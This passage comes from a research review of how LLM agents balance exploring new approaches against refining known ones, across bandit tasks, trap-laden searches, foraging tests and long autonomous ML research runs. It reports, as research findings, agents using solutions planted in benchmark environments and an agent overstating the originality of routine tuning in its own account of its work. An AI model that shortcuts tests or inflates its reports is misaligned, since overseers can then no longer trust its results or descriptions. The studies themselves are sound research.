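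*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) uses two measures that help to separate luck from skill. The exploitation rate is how often an agent picks the option with the highest average payoff so far, and regret is how much lower its total payoff is than if it had always picked the best option. An agent that sticks with the first option that succeeds will have a high exploitation rate in every run, but its regret will be low only when that option happens to be the best. We therefore need to look at the spread of regret across many runs to see how early commitment affects performance.

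Bandit scores also combine two abilities, learning about the options and using what was learned. Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested these separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* To test exploitation, they gave models a record of past choices and payoffs and asked for the best next choice, in tasks where the payoffs could depend on the circumstances of each round. Models that reason at length before answering were the most promising, though often too slow or expensive to be practical. Tools or a summary of the record helped the other models on problems of medium difficulty, but these models still did worse than simple linear regression. Models were more useful for exploration when there were very many possible actions with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest good candidates to try. A research agent may likewise be good at suggesting promising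 approaches but poor at using the results of forty past experiments to decide which approach to spend the next ten hours on.

*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates exploration from exploitation. After each episode, the experimenters calculate the best score possible using only what the agent has seen. If this score is below the true maximum, the agent explored too little, and any further shortfall in its actual score comes from failing to use what it knew. Models with stronger language and reasoning abilities tended to explore better.

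### Searches with traps

Bandit tasks score an agent on its total payoff across all rounds, but the three search tasks in *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) score only the best solution it finds, as most research runs do. Each task allows a fixed number of queries and contains traps, which are mediocre solutions that an agent finds early and can easily use all its queries on. The paper also provides a simple baseline program of a few lines for each task.

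In HillSearch, the agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve between 0 and 10. With each query, it names a number and learns the curve's height there. The curve has seven low hills, none higher than 5, and one peak of height 20. The peak rises above the low hills only over a stretch about 0.24 wide, so an agent that climbs the first hill it finds will probably miss it. The baseline chooses 80% of its queries at random from the whole range and uses the rest near the best point found.

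In TreeSearch, the agent starts at the root of a tree with 772 nodes and can query any node next to one it has already seen. Six branches lead from the root, and each splits into five chains. Three of the branches are traps. Their first node is worth 2, and the value rises by 1 at each of the next six steps but hardly rises after that, though the chains go on for about 40 nodes. The three good branches start at 1 but gain 4 at every step, reaching the maximum of 45 at the twelfth node. The baseline picks its next node at random, with a preference for nodes whose parent had a high value.

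In MaxSatSearch, the agent sets 15 switches on or off and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty are copies of the same condition, which requires four particular switches to be in the right positions. Getting three of the four right earns no credit, so changing one switch at a time doesn't show the agent that it is getting closer. A random setting has a 1 in 16 chance of meeting the condition. With 48 queries, the baseline tries 24 random settings, which gives it a 79% chance of meeting the condition at least once, and then makes small changes to the best one.

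The table shows average scores as a share of the maximum.

| Task and budget | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | Qwen3-4B, a small open model | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HillSearch, 36 queries | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| HillSearch, 48 queries | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| TreeSearch, 36 queries | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
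| TreeSearch, 48 queries | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| TreeSearch, 60 queries | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| MaxSatSearch, 36 queries | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| MaxSatSearch, 48 queries | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.84 |

The baseline beat every model at every budget. When JafariRaviz and colleagues examined runs of Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, they found that it committed early in all three tasks. In one failed HillSearch run, it spread out its first six queries and made the other 42 near low hills. In TreeSearch, it followed almost every branch it entered to the end, and in MaxSatSearch it usually changed only a few switches at a time. Extra queries helped the models less than they helped the baselines, as we would expect if the models used them to refine a poor solution.

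Larger models and more reasoning did not reliably fix this. GPT-5 mini did worse in every row with medium reasoning than with minimal reasoning, and on TreeSearch the small Qwen3-4B beat GPT-5 at all three budgets. GPT-5 ran only with minimal reasoning, so its scores don't show how well it could do with more.

Missing the peak in HillSearch is partly excusable because the agent's instructions mentioned that the curve might have many local maximums, but not that one peak was very narrow and four times as high as any other. An agent that expected a smoother curve could reasonably stop exploring earlier, while the people who wrote the baseline knew what kind of curve they had built.

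This explanation doesn't apply to TreeSearch, because the agent had a full list of the tree's connections and the instructions stated that the values of neighboring nodes never differ by more than 4. An agent that saw a chain rise by 4 could be sure that no other chain rose faster. It could look two nodes deep into all six branches with 12 queries, identify the good ones, and reach the end of a good chain with ten more. So 22 queries are enough for a perfect score, but GPT-5 averaged 0.77 with 60.

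### Splitting the same budget into threads

JafariRaviz and colleagues also divided the budget among several independent threads and kept the best result. Four threads of 12 queries use the same budget as one thread of 48. An agent with a single thread could make the same 48 queries, and could also use early results to choose later ones, so splitting can never beat the best single-thread strategy. If splitting raises an agent's score, the agent's single-thread score must have been below the best possible by at least that amount.

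On TreeSearch with 48 queries, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with one thread, 0.74 with two, 0.78 with three and 0.94 with four. An agent that picked one of the six branches at random in each thread and followed it to the end would produce almost the same pattern. With one thread, it would have a 50% chance of reaching the maximum. Otherwise it would spend about 40 queries on a chain that never gets much above a third of the maximum, so its average would be around 0.7. With four threads, the chance that at least one starts in a good branch is 15 in 16, and each thread's 12 queries are just enough to reach the end of a good chain, so the average would be 0.95.

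Each thread needs enough queries for a good approach to succeed. Splitting 36 queries into three threads raised GPT-5's TreeSearch score from 0.58 to 0.93, but splitting them into four raised it only to 0.65, because nine queries are too few to reach the end of a twelve-node chain. Splitting also doesn't help an agent that already searches well. Qwen3-4B scored 0.91 on TreeSearch with 48 queries in one thread and did no better with two, three or four. On MaxSatSearch, GPT-5 scored slightly higher with two threads than with one, and slightly lower with three or four.

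Splitting generally helps when a longer run adds little to the chance of success. For example, if doubling the budget raises that chance only from 20% to 25%, two independent runs of half the length do better, with a 36% chance that at least one succeeds. JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that when the chance of success follows a certain curve with diminishing returns, splitting helps only below some budget.

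They also tried replacing the history with a summary at regular intervals, but only on Qwen2.5-7B. Given 48 queries, its HillSearch score rose from 0.33 to 0.62 with six summaries, its TreeSearch score from 0.71 to 0.82 with three or four, and its MaxSatSearch score from 0.45 to 0.66 with four. Summaries also helped on 50 randomly generated versions of each task, but the model still scored below the baselines.

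The summaries may have helped mainly by pointing the agent towards what it had neglected, rather than by removing the old text. The HillSearch summary listed the gaps the agent had not explored and included a question about whether it was stuck near a local maximum. The MaxSatSearch summary listed how often each switch had been on or off. None of this information was new. Separating the two effects would require testing a summary without these cues and a full history with them.

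### Counting errors from actions

A low score doesn't show which of an agent's steps were mistakes. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to count mistakes from the steps alone, without assuming any particular best strategy. The agents walk around a grid and see only which moves are possible from their current square. Some squares hold subtasks, and an agent can complete a subtask only after completing any others it depends on. The subtasks have meaningless labels, so the agent can't guess from general knowledge what comes next.

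At each step, the method identifies the squares the agent should head for. If the agent knows of no subtask it can complete, it has to explore, so the targets are the unvisited squares. If it can complete the final goal, the target is the goal's square. If it can complete some other subtask and there are still unvisited squares, both the subtask's square and the unvisited squares count as targets. A step is an error if it neither reaches a target nor brings the agent closer to one. To catch agents that wander back and forth between targets, the method also counts some repeated loops and visits as errors when the agent has made no progress in the meantime.

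Among 13 models, those with fewer exploration errors succeeded far more often (R² = 0.947), while exploitation errors had almost no relationship with success (R² = 0.006). This difference is partly a result of how the task works, since an agent can't complete a subtask it has never found. The best models reached the goal every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 tended to walk there through squares it already knew, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept visiting new ones on the way. In one example, the two routes were equally long.

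When the scaffold gave GPT-4.1 an organized record of the map and subtasks, the success rate rose from 63% to 93% and the rate of exploration errors fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Part of what looks like a poor exploration strategy is therefore poor record-keeping, since an agent can't choose well where to go next if it has lost track of where it has been. Adding one sentence that told GPT-4.1 to prioritize exploration also reduced exploration errors.

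This measure would miss the mistake that matters most on long tasks, which is choosing badly between exploring and completing a known subtask. When both are acceptable, Park and colleagues count either as correct. By the same standard, an agent that spent forty hours making small but real improvements to its first design would make no errors.

Agents can also explore and then ignore what they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues placed complete solutions in the environments of three standard benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. Agents came across it in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, the help text described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The model gpt-oss-120b saw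 that text in 97.5% of runs but used the command in only 0.5%.

How often agents used the planted solution also depended on their tools, reasoning effort and instructions, which should matter little to an agent that avoids the file because using it looks like cheating. On SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, removing a dedicated file-editing tool and leaving only the command line roughly doubled how often agents used the solution. On Terminal-Bench, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased the rate from 11% to 37%. Instructions to explore first and to investigate every file also increased it, and the instruction that increased it most also worked best on the original Terminal-Bench, which has no planted solutions.

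On a research task, an agent with this habit could quickly test a new approach, get an excellent result and still carry on with its old plan. The test would be wasted effort, so counting the approaches an agent has tried can overstate how well it explored.

### Possible causes in training

One explanation for these habits is that training rewards greediness. Early commitment often works, so training that rewards average payoffs may reinforce it even if it occasionally fails badly. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) tested this by training language models on bandits. Some models learned by imitating a good exploration algorithm and others by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that earn reward. Both methods often produced strategies that exploited more and earned higher average returns, but could be less robust in the long term. Training can therefore create greediness even when the task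 is meant to teach exploration, though this doesn't show that general-purpose models became greedy in this way.

Narrow training may be another cause. Engländer and colleagues trained one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks, then tested both on AppWorld with the planted solutions. The copy trained on AppWorld succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%), but it used the planted solution less often and solved fewer tasks when given ten attempts at each (65.8% against 69.0%). Its attempts were apparently more alike, so repeating them helped less.

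The same study suggests that the habit of using a familiar editing tool comes from pre-training, the first stage of training on large amounts of text. A copy that had never used the editor during its latest training still ignored the planted solution more often when the editor was available. But the copy was built from a model that had already been trained further after pre-training, so the habit could have come from any earlier stage.

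Training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because better records improved GPT-4.1's exploration on the grid without any change to the model, and summaries did the same for Qwen2.5-7B. Training may give a model a tendency to commit early, which a long or disorganized history then makes worse. None of these experiments varied both the training and the history, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

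### Older models and small tasks

The scores of GPT-5 and the smaller models are a poor guide to how much the strongest agents of late 2026 would lose on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro already had perfect success on the grid when Park and colleagues tested them, and higher reasoning effort made gpt-oss-120b much more likely to use what it found. But reasoning made GPT-5 mini worse at all three searches, so we can't assume that better reasoning removes the habit.

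Research agents can also write and run code. The agents in the experiment had to choose each query themselves, but a coding agent could write the HillSearch baseline, which is only a few lines long, and run it. Similarly, an agent on a long task can use a search program to choose a learning rate. It can't easily use one to choose between two kinds of network, because the program would need working code for both.

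Small tasks also remove most of the knowledge an agent would normally use. This could make agents look worse than they are, since language models are good at suggesting sensible candidates. But knowledge doesn't always help. When Park and colleagues replaced the meaningless labels with steps in cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's stayed at 25% and it made more exploration errors.

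Early commitment has appeared in bandits, searches and delegation, with models from several companies, so it is reasonable to look for it in long runs. These tests don't show how much it hurts performance there, because their traps are designed to be bad, while an agent's first approach to a research problem is often one that many people have used successfully.

### Tests of patch leaving

None of these tasks requires the agent to decide how long to stay with an approach that yields less and less. The closest existing test with a known optimum is a fishing game in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), adapted from an earlier experiment with people. The player fills a net with one kind of animal at a time, and each round brings new offers of crabs, octopuses and fish. Taking a different animal starts a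 new net and loses everything in the old one. Because the offers change, giving up a half-full net is sometimes the best choice.

The experimenters calculated the value of switching at each point and estimated how high it had to be for a player to be equally likely to switch or stay. This threshold would be 0 for a perfect player, and a higher threshold means the player stayed too long.

| Player | Switching point | Nets filled |
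|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has no switching point because it changed animals in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, switched too early. GPT-5 stayed too long by a clear margin but filled only 5% fewer nets than people, whose own switching was far from perfect. Qwen3 32B had a better switching point than GPT-5 but filled fewer nets, partly because it often chose badly after switching. Molinaro and colleagues note that the data from the original experiment were public, so a model may have seen them in training.

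A different kind of evidence comes from asking models to name as many animals as they can. People usually name several of one kind, such as farm animals, and then move on to another. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (Leckie, Todd and Foster, 2026) examines this pattern in five open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Four of the models were studied with a tool that estimates from internal activity which words a model is likely to produce. As the unused animals of the current kind dropped out of the 25 strongest candidates, the model became more likely to switch. Directly altering models' internal activity could also make them switch more or less often. So something like patch leaving happens inside these models, but switching carries no penalty in this task, and the experiment doesn't show whether the switches come at the best time.

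Other foraging studies compare agents with baselines weaker than the optimal strategy. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), models searching for energy in a simulated world made more long moves than a random walker, and their paths resembled those of animals that search intensively near food. In *LLM-Foraging* (2026), robot teams directed by a language model collected more resources than teams directed by a controller with fixed settings in 33 of 36 conditions. The advantage was largest where resources were clustered.

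In *PatchScout* (West and Dragut, 2026), language models collect web pages on a theme, but a formula in the scaffold decides when to leave a group of linked pages. Under one formula, the system left a group when its share of useful pages fell below the average of earlier groups. While looking for US universities, it visited 2,457 pages in a single group. Nearly all of them were relevant, but they came from only 28 web domains. When the theme was support programs for autistic students, most groups contained nothing useful, so formulas based on past averages soon set the bar so low that almost any group passed, and a fixed minimum worked better. An agent that has had only failures could make the same mistake by lowering its standards until even a poor approach seems worth continuing.

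Researchers have tested other kinds of AI on patch foraging itself. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), programs learned by trial and error to collect apples, using a model they had learned to predict how their surroundings would change. Their behavior came close to the best strategy under the marginal value theorem, but they stayed in patches somewhat too long, as most animals do. They saw only part of their surroundings and the apples grew back partly at random, so some of the extra time may have been a sensible response to uncertainty. These programs had also practiced in the environment, whereas a language model agent usually has to get its decision right in a single run.

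No published study appears to have tested how language models leave depleting patches while varying the effort of setting up at a new one or the richness of the alternatives. A simple experiment would have the agent harvest from one site at a time. At a standard site, the first harvest yields 20 points and each later one yields 80% of the one before. A harvest takes one turn, and moving to a fresh site takes a number of turns that the experimenter sets. The agent is told these rules and the total number of turns. The best length of stay at a standard site over a long game can then be calculated.

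| Turns needed to move | First harvest at other sites | Best stay at a standard site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points at all of them | 3 harvests |
| 10 | 20 points at all of them | 7 harvests |
| 4 | 40 points at half of them | 3 harvests |
| 4 | 10 points at half of them | 6 harvests |

In a game with a fixed end, a computer can work backwards from the last turn to find the exact best strategy. The instructions should describe the mix of patches because agents may not learn it quickly enough. Kilpatrick and El Hady (2026), in *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging*, found in simulations that using up a patch speeds up learning about its yield rate but not about the mix of patches in the environment.

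The experimenters would have to record how long agents stay as well as how much they score. An agent that always left after five harvests, regardless of how long moving takes, would still lose only 8% of the possible points when moving takes one turn and 4% when it takes ten. As a check, they could double every payoff, which should not change how long it is best to stay.

A second version could test for myopia, where an agent weighs only the next step. In the original ten-turn condition, the agent would give one command to move and then wait. In the second version, it would have to give ten separate commands and could turn back after any of them. The best strategy is the same in both versions because the agent learns nothing on the way. A myopic agent would leave much later in the second version, or never leave.

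Current models were almost certainly trained on text about Charnov's theorem, so experimenters should also disguise the task, for example as a choice between tuning one program and building another. If an agent solves the berry-picking version but stays too long with one program in the disguised version, it can use the rule but fails to apply it to its own work.

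## How agents spend long runs on research tasks with a score

On a real research task, nobody can calculate the best strategy, but the log of a run usually records what the agent tried, in what order, and how each experiment scored. That is often enough to tell whether the agent stayed with an approach that had stopped improving the score.

### Reading a log

The following procedure applies the marginal value theorem in hindsight.

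1. Label each experiment as a new approach or a refinement. Many experiments fall in between, so a third label is useful. In *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (2026), a language model that directs a research loop chooses between refining the best solution so far, adding a new mechanism to it, and starting a new direction from a clean baseline.
2. Mark each plateau, a long stretch in which the best score doesn't rise by more than chance could explain. Running one version several times with different random seeds gives an idea of how much scores vary by chance.
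3. Calculate the average gain per experiment before the plateau, during it, and after the agent next switched. Include the failed attempts that followed the switch. If experiments differ a lot in length, use the gain per hour instead.
4. Check what the agent could have known and done at the time, including its tools, its instructions and the budget it had left.

If gains were much faster after the switch than before it, the agent probably switched too late. A single switch could succeed by luck, so it helps to have other runs on the same task. Cai and colleagues found that independent runs levelled off at quite different scores, each in its own "idea basin", or region of similar solutions. A run that stalls well below another run's score has exhausted its approach, but higher scores are still possible on the task.

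Because labelling hundreds of experiments by hand is slow, *JANUS* (2026) uses the model GPT-5.6 Sol to read each proposal and score from 0 to 1 how strongly it explores. The scores are then averaged over seven experiments to make trends easier to see. The judge sees only what the agent wrote before the experiment, so a good result can't raise the score of a small change, though an exaggerated description can.

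### One agent for ten weeks

Safdar and Saadeldin published an unusually complete log of their agent's work on improving a vision transformer. The agent used about 2,400 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to test roughly a hundred hypotheses, changing one thing for each. A vision transformer is a neural network that normally compares different parts of a picture, but this one could compare only channels, the separate feature maps the network computes from the whole picture. Most published recipes don't fit such a design, so the agent could not simply copy one.

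The first experiment added a standard layer that the baseline lacked, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.67% to 91.08%, about 80% of the total gain on that dataset. This share understates the later experiments. The first experiment removed 71% of the errors, and the later ones together removed 62% of those that remained. The first gain also provides little evidence about exploration, because the missing layer was an obvious thing to try.

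The table divides the CIFAR-10 experiments, numbered H1 to H67 with a few gaps, into five stretches.

| Experiments | Changes kept | Total gain | Average gain per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1–H6 | 4 of 6 | 22.85 points | 3.81 points |
| H7–H13 | 5 of 7 | 1.59 points | 0.23 points |
| H14–H30 | 6 of 17 | 0.99 points | 0.06 points |
| H31–H42 | 0 of 12 | 0 | 0 |
| H43–H67 | 8 of 21 | 1.49 points | 0.07 points |

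After H42, Safdar and Saadeldin gave the agent access to papers, code repositories and a library of models. They explicitly allowed it to change the code, and required it to cite a published result for each hypothesis or label the hypothesis as its own extrapolation. Progress resumed, and half of the new gain came from extra outputs that helped train the middle of the network.

In hindsight, the agent should have changed direction soon after H23. The ten experiments up to that point gained 0.08 points each, the next nineteen gained only 0.01 each, and those after the change gained 0.07 each. However, the later gains depended on tools and permissions that the agent didn't have at H23, so we can't blame it for the whole delay. Some of the gains are also too small to trust. The agent kept H30 for an improvement of 0.01 points, or one picture in 10,000, but discarded H55, which improved the score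 by the same amount.

The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76% after H42, but this is a poor measure of exploration. The log lists the decisive first experiment as a settings change, because the code already contained the missing layer and the agent only had to switch it on. It lists a later adjustment to some loss weights as a code change. In the second and third phases, which used harder datasets, the agent never restarted from a discarded version. By the three-way labels, it mostly refined its best design or added mechanisms to it, and hardly ever started a new direction.

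In the third phase, on the much larger ImageNet collection, two of the agent's 18 hypotheses improved the score, by a total of 0.26 points. After the second improvement, the agent tried five variations of the same block, all of which failed. In its notes, it recognized the plateau and repeatedly called for a pivot to "a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was usually another variation. When it finally tried a different operator, the score fell by 0.52 points.

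### Did the keep-or-revert rule cause the greed?

Safdar and Saadeldin argue that most of this greed came from their scaffold. It was a greedy loop, so any agent that followed its rules would have looked greedy. They attribute a smaller part to the model. After a bold idea failed, the agent made only small changes for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt, and its literature searches kept returning to the same well-known papers.

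Safdar and Saadeldin's main evidence is that the agent began to propose code changes after H42 although the model was the same. But the keep-or-revert rule was also the same, so the change in behavior shows that the agent responded to its tools, permissions or instructions, and it isn't evidence about the rule's effect. They acknowledge that they changed several things at once in a single run and that their division of the blame is a hypothesis. They also point out that the agent's notes included plans to go back to an earlier version if progress stalled, which is suggestive, but the agent never carried out such a plan.

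The rule could still have discouraged new approaches indirectly, since a rational agent won't start one that the scaffold will discard before it can catch up. The requirement to change one thing at a time also excludes many new approaches. The agent's caution may have been a sensible response to its scaffold, and this log doesn't provide enough evidence to distinguish that from myopia. A proper test would run the same agent on the same problem several times each with and without the rule.

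Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *TraceML*, came closer to such a test. They ran two scaffolds on seven past Kaggle machine-learning competitions, with the same model (GPT-5.4 mini), task prompt and twelve-hour budget. Codex, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, worked on one version at a time in a single folder, while MLEvolve kept a tree of versions. They counted an edit as a pivot if it changed the backbone (the main pretrained network), the data representation, the training objective or the validation method. Pivots made up 9% of Codex's edits and 58% of MLEvolve's, compared with 25% of edits by people who had entered the same competitions.

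A sixfold difference with the same model is good evidence that scaffolds strongly affect how often agents switch. But Codex rarely pivoted even though nothing forced it to revert an edit that lowered the score. MLEvolve's extra pivots didn't help on average, since its improvements and setbacks cancelled out in the three steps after a pivot. People had slightly more improvements than setbacks over the same number of steps. They had worked over weeks rather than hours, so their 25% is useful for comparison, but agents need not match it.

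People also returned to approaches they had dropped. The best performers did so in 9% of the versions where it was possible, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the version they went back to. Codex returned once in all its runs, and MLEvolve never did. MLEvolve's zero may partly result from how Yan and colleagues split its tree into separate paths, which would make a jump back to an earlier branch look like a new path.

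Some of the bias probably comes from the models. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have a team of agents produce a machine-learning paper without human help. Three failed, and one recurring problem was that the agents preferred defaults common in training data. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that scaffolds shape greed, but not the narrower claim that the keep-or-revert rule caused most of it.

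### Narrowing without the rule

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with fewer constraints. Each agent had twelve hours and eight GPUs to improve a published scientific model, given its paper and data, and could run experiments in parallel and combine changes freely. The 20 benchmarks ranged from protein sequences to images of Mars, and at least one agent beat the published result on every benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 improved the scores by 10.4% on average, and Codex, here with GPT-5.4, by 4.4%.

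Agents still narrowed their search during the runs. They tried varied ideas at first, but once something worked, they turned to exhaustive tuning and to averaging several models. An agent might find in the first hour that a certain activation function helped, then spend most of the remaining eleven hours on learning rates and random seeds. The instructions somewhat favored this narrowing, since they told agents to "hill-climb" the score, keep only the best trained models and delete the rest. But no rule required agents to revert a change that failed.

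The agents also overstated how original their work was. Claude repeatedly presented a cosine learning-rate schedule, which has been standard for years, as a creative breakthrough. Anyone who labels a log using the agent's own descriptions would count such tuning as exploration.

Agents often left GPUs idle because they ran experiments one after another that could have run in parallel. An agent with idle GPUs can tune its best model on one GPU and test a different approach on another. It still has to write the code for the new approach, but the test uses computing time that would otherwise be wasted. This weakens the usual argument for sticking with one approach, which is that trying a new one takes time away from refinement.

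Zhong and colleagues tested how much tuning alone could achieve by restricting Claude Opus to searching over the existing settings on six benchmarks. On a power-grid benchmark, tuning improved the score by 4.6%, compared with an average of 48% over four unrestricted runs. On the Mars benchmark the figures were 4.3% and 46%, but on two others tuning achieved nearly half of the unrestricted gain. The creators of half of the 20 published models had already tuned them, so in foraging terms many of the agents were searching a partly depleted patch.

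The four unrestricted power-grid runs improved the score by 64%, 65%, 33% and 29%. Only the two better runs found the crucial idea, a different training objective. Someone reading only the logs of the other two would see large gains and no obvious mistake. We know that the agent missed something in those runs only because we can compare them with the better ones.

Zhong and colleagues then gave agents three instruction files, which they call plug-in skills. The first told the agent to review the literature before writing code, to act as a "crazy research scientist" who disdains tuning, and to plan bold experiments ahead of safe ones. The second explained how to keep the GPUs busy. The third made the agent check every hour whether it was still designing creative experiments or only tweaking settings.

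With these files, the average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1% for Claude Opus and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex. Opus did better on 18 of the 20 benchmarks and Codex on 12. A few very large gains raised the averages, and the median improvement for Opus rose from 5.6% to 8.5%. The agents had the same models, hours and GPUs as before, so they could have used their earlier budgets better. How much of the gain came from extra exploration is unclear, because the files also changed what the agents read and how they used the hardware. Zhong and colleagues also wrote the files after studying failures on the same benchmarks.

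The files did not prevent agents from narrowing their search in longer runs. In a three-day run on a harder power-grid task, Claude Opus tried several architectures in the first twelve hours, then spent the remaining sixty on six rounds of learning-rate tuning. It reduced the error by 88%. Codex, with the same files and budget, spent about a day on architectures and training objectives before it combined its network with a classical equation solver, which reduced the error by 99.5%. A more accurate approach was therefore available while Claude was tuning, although it took about sixteen times as long per prediction in batches.

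### Architecture search or tuning?

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion from 10,469 experiments. Over 27 days, two agents based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for a model that detects collisions in dashcam videos. They chose from 108,000 combinations of options, including six backbones for extracting features from video frames and five encoders for combining those features over time.

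Li grouped the experiments that shared a backbone and an encoder, then used analysis of variance to split the variation in scores into differences between groups and differences within them. Differences between groups reflect the architecture, while differences within a group reflect settings such as the learning rate.

| Experiments analysed | Variation explained by architecture |
|---|---|
| 838 run after the last major bug fix | 94% |
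| 1,299 from the whole project | 79% |
| 110, with ten from each group | 50% |
| 31 random combinations on a second dataset | 75% |

Li concludes from the 94% that the agents carried out genuine architecture search. But the figure measures how much architecture affected the scores, not how much effort the agents put into exploring architectures. Suppose an agent runs 10 experiments with a bad architecture that scores 0.5 and 990 with a good one whose scores average 0.9 and typically vary by 0.01. Architecture would still explain 94% of the variation, even though the agent spent 99% of its experiments on tuning. The 75% comes from randomly chosen combinations, so it isn't evidence of how agents behave.

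The project's agents spent about ten days on backbones designed for still images before they proposed V-JEPA 2, which is designed for video. That backbone eventually accounted for 53% of all experiments and all of the best hundred. Li also tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly the experiments were spread over the menu. It fell from about 2.8 to 0.8 as the agents settled on V-JEPA 2, then rose to 3.8. The agents did return to exploring, but diversity rules in their instructions periodically forced them to.

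Switching was also unusually easy, because the agents could select another architecture by changing an entry in a configuration file, and most experiments took three to ten minutes. The marginal value theorem predicts short stays when switching takes so little time, so agents that switched often here might still stay with one approach for a long time in projects where they have to write each new approach themselves.

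After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. But this count starts after the last bug fix, when the agents had already seen the results of thousands of earlier experiments. The bugs also made the log misleading, because for much of the project the software ignored the agents' choice of loss function and pooling method (how the model condenses a video's features into one summary). The log therefore records trials of approaches that were never tested.

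### Failed ideas that came back

Agents can also waste effort by repeating experiments. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers twelve weeks of autoresearch on Amazon's book recommendations, with more than 220 experiments on two systems. An experiment took 9 to 19 hours on the first system and 6 to 52 minutes on the second. On the second, the agent tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times across several runs. Every attempt failed, although the agent had written instructions that 100 epochs caused overfitting and should not be tested again.

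The agent justified these repeats by arguing that the context had changed, which is sometimes a good reason. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, blending pairs of training images lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 points on CIFAR-100, which has more categories. When a failed idea reappears in a log, we should check whether anything relevant has changed since the first attempt.

The Amazon agents also stayed too long with some ideas. One run on the faster system spent ten experiments in a row on an extra training objective that made almost no difference. These experiments were short, so little time was lost, but ten on the slower system would have taken four to eight days. Chandran and colleagues say that the agent treated a 15-hour experiment as no more consequential than a 30-minute test. If so, it was ignoring how long experiments take, which every rational rule for search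 depends on. But their evidence is a handful of incidents, and they did not vary the length of experiments while keeping the task the same.

On the slower system, a second model intervened whenever the best score had risen by less than 8% over five experiments. Chandran and colleagues chose five because a window of three reacted to noise and one of eight wasted computing time. In the most successful case, the second model wrote that the problem lay in the input data rather than the model's design, and the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% over the next three experiments. They conclude that agents work well within one paradigm but need outside help to leave it.

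The second model was Claude Opus 4.6 and the research agent was the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the advice may have helped because it came from a stronger model. On the faster system, the agent nearly doubled the score, from 0.348 to 0.691, before any human redirected it. When the researchers later switched it to a different kind of input, the best score fell to 0.633, partly because of a constraint they had added earlier. Their next switch raised it to 0.735. Human redirection also had uncertain results, and judging by the first switch alone, the agent should have kept its previous kind of input.

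## How agents spend long runs when feedback is slow or missing

In the runs described so far, the agent could check a score within minutes or hours. Many research questions have no such score. Suppose the classifier agent had to explain why small networks misclassify certain photographs, instead of shrinking a network. No score would rise as its explanation improved, so it could not measure its rate of gain, which Charnov's rule compares with an average. It would have to judge whether an approach was failing, usually from small experiments and reviews by other copies of the model.

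A failed small experiment can be weak evidence against an idea, because small experiments often have low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and a small test would confirm it 30% of the time if it is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. If the test fails, the idea still has a 42% chance of being right. If a larger test would confirm a right idea 90% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 10%. An agent that drops the idea after either failure ignores this difference in the strength of the evidence.

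### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took one question from each of two papers that were not yet public, gave each question to an agent, and asked the original authors to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

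The first question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by making particular changes to its parameters. The second was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model that predicts from tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The detector had to use features specific to this type of model.

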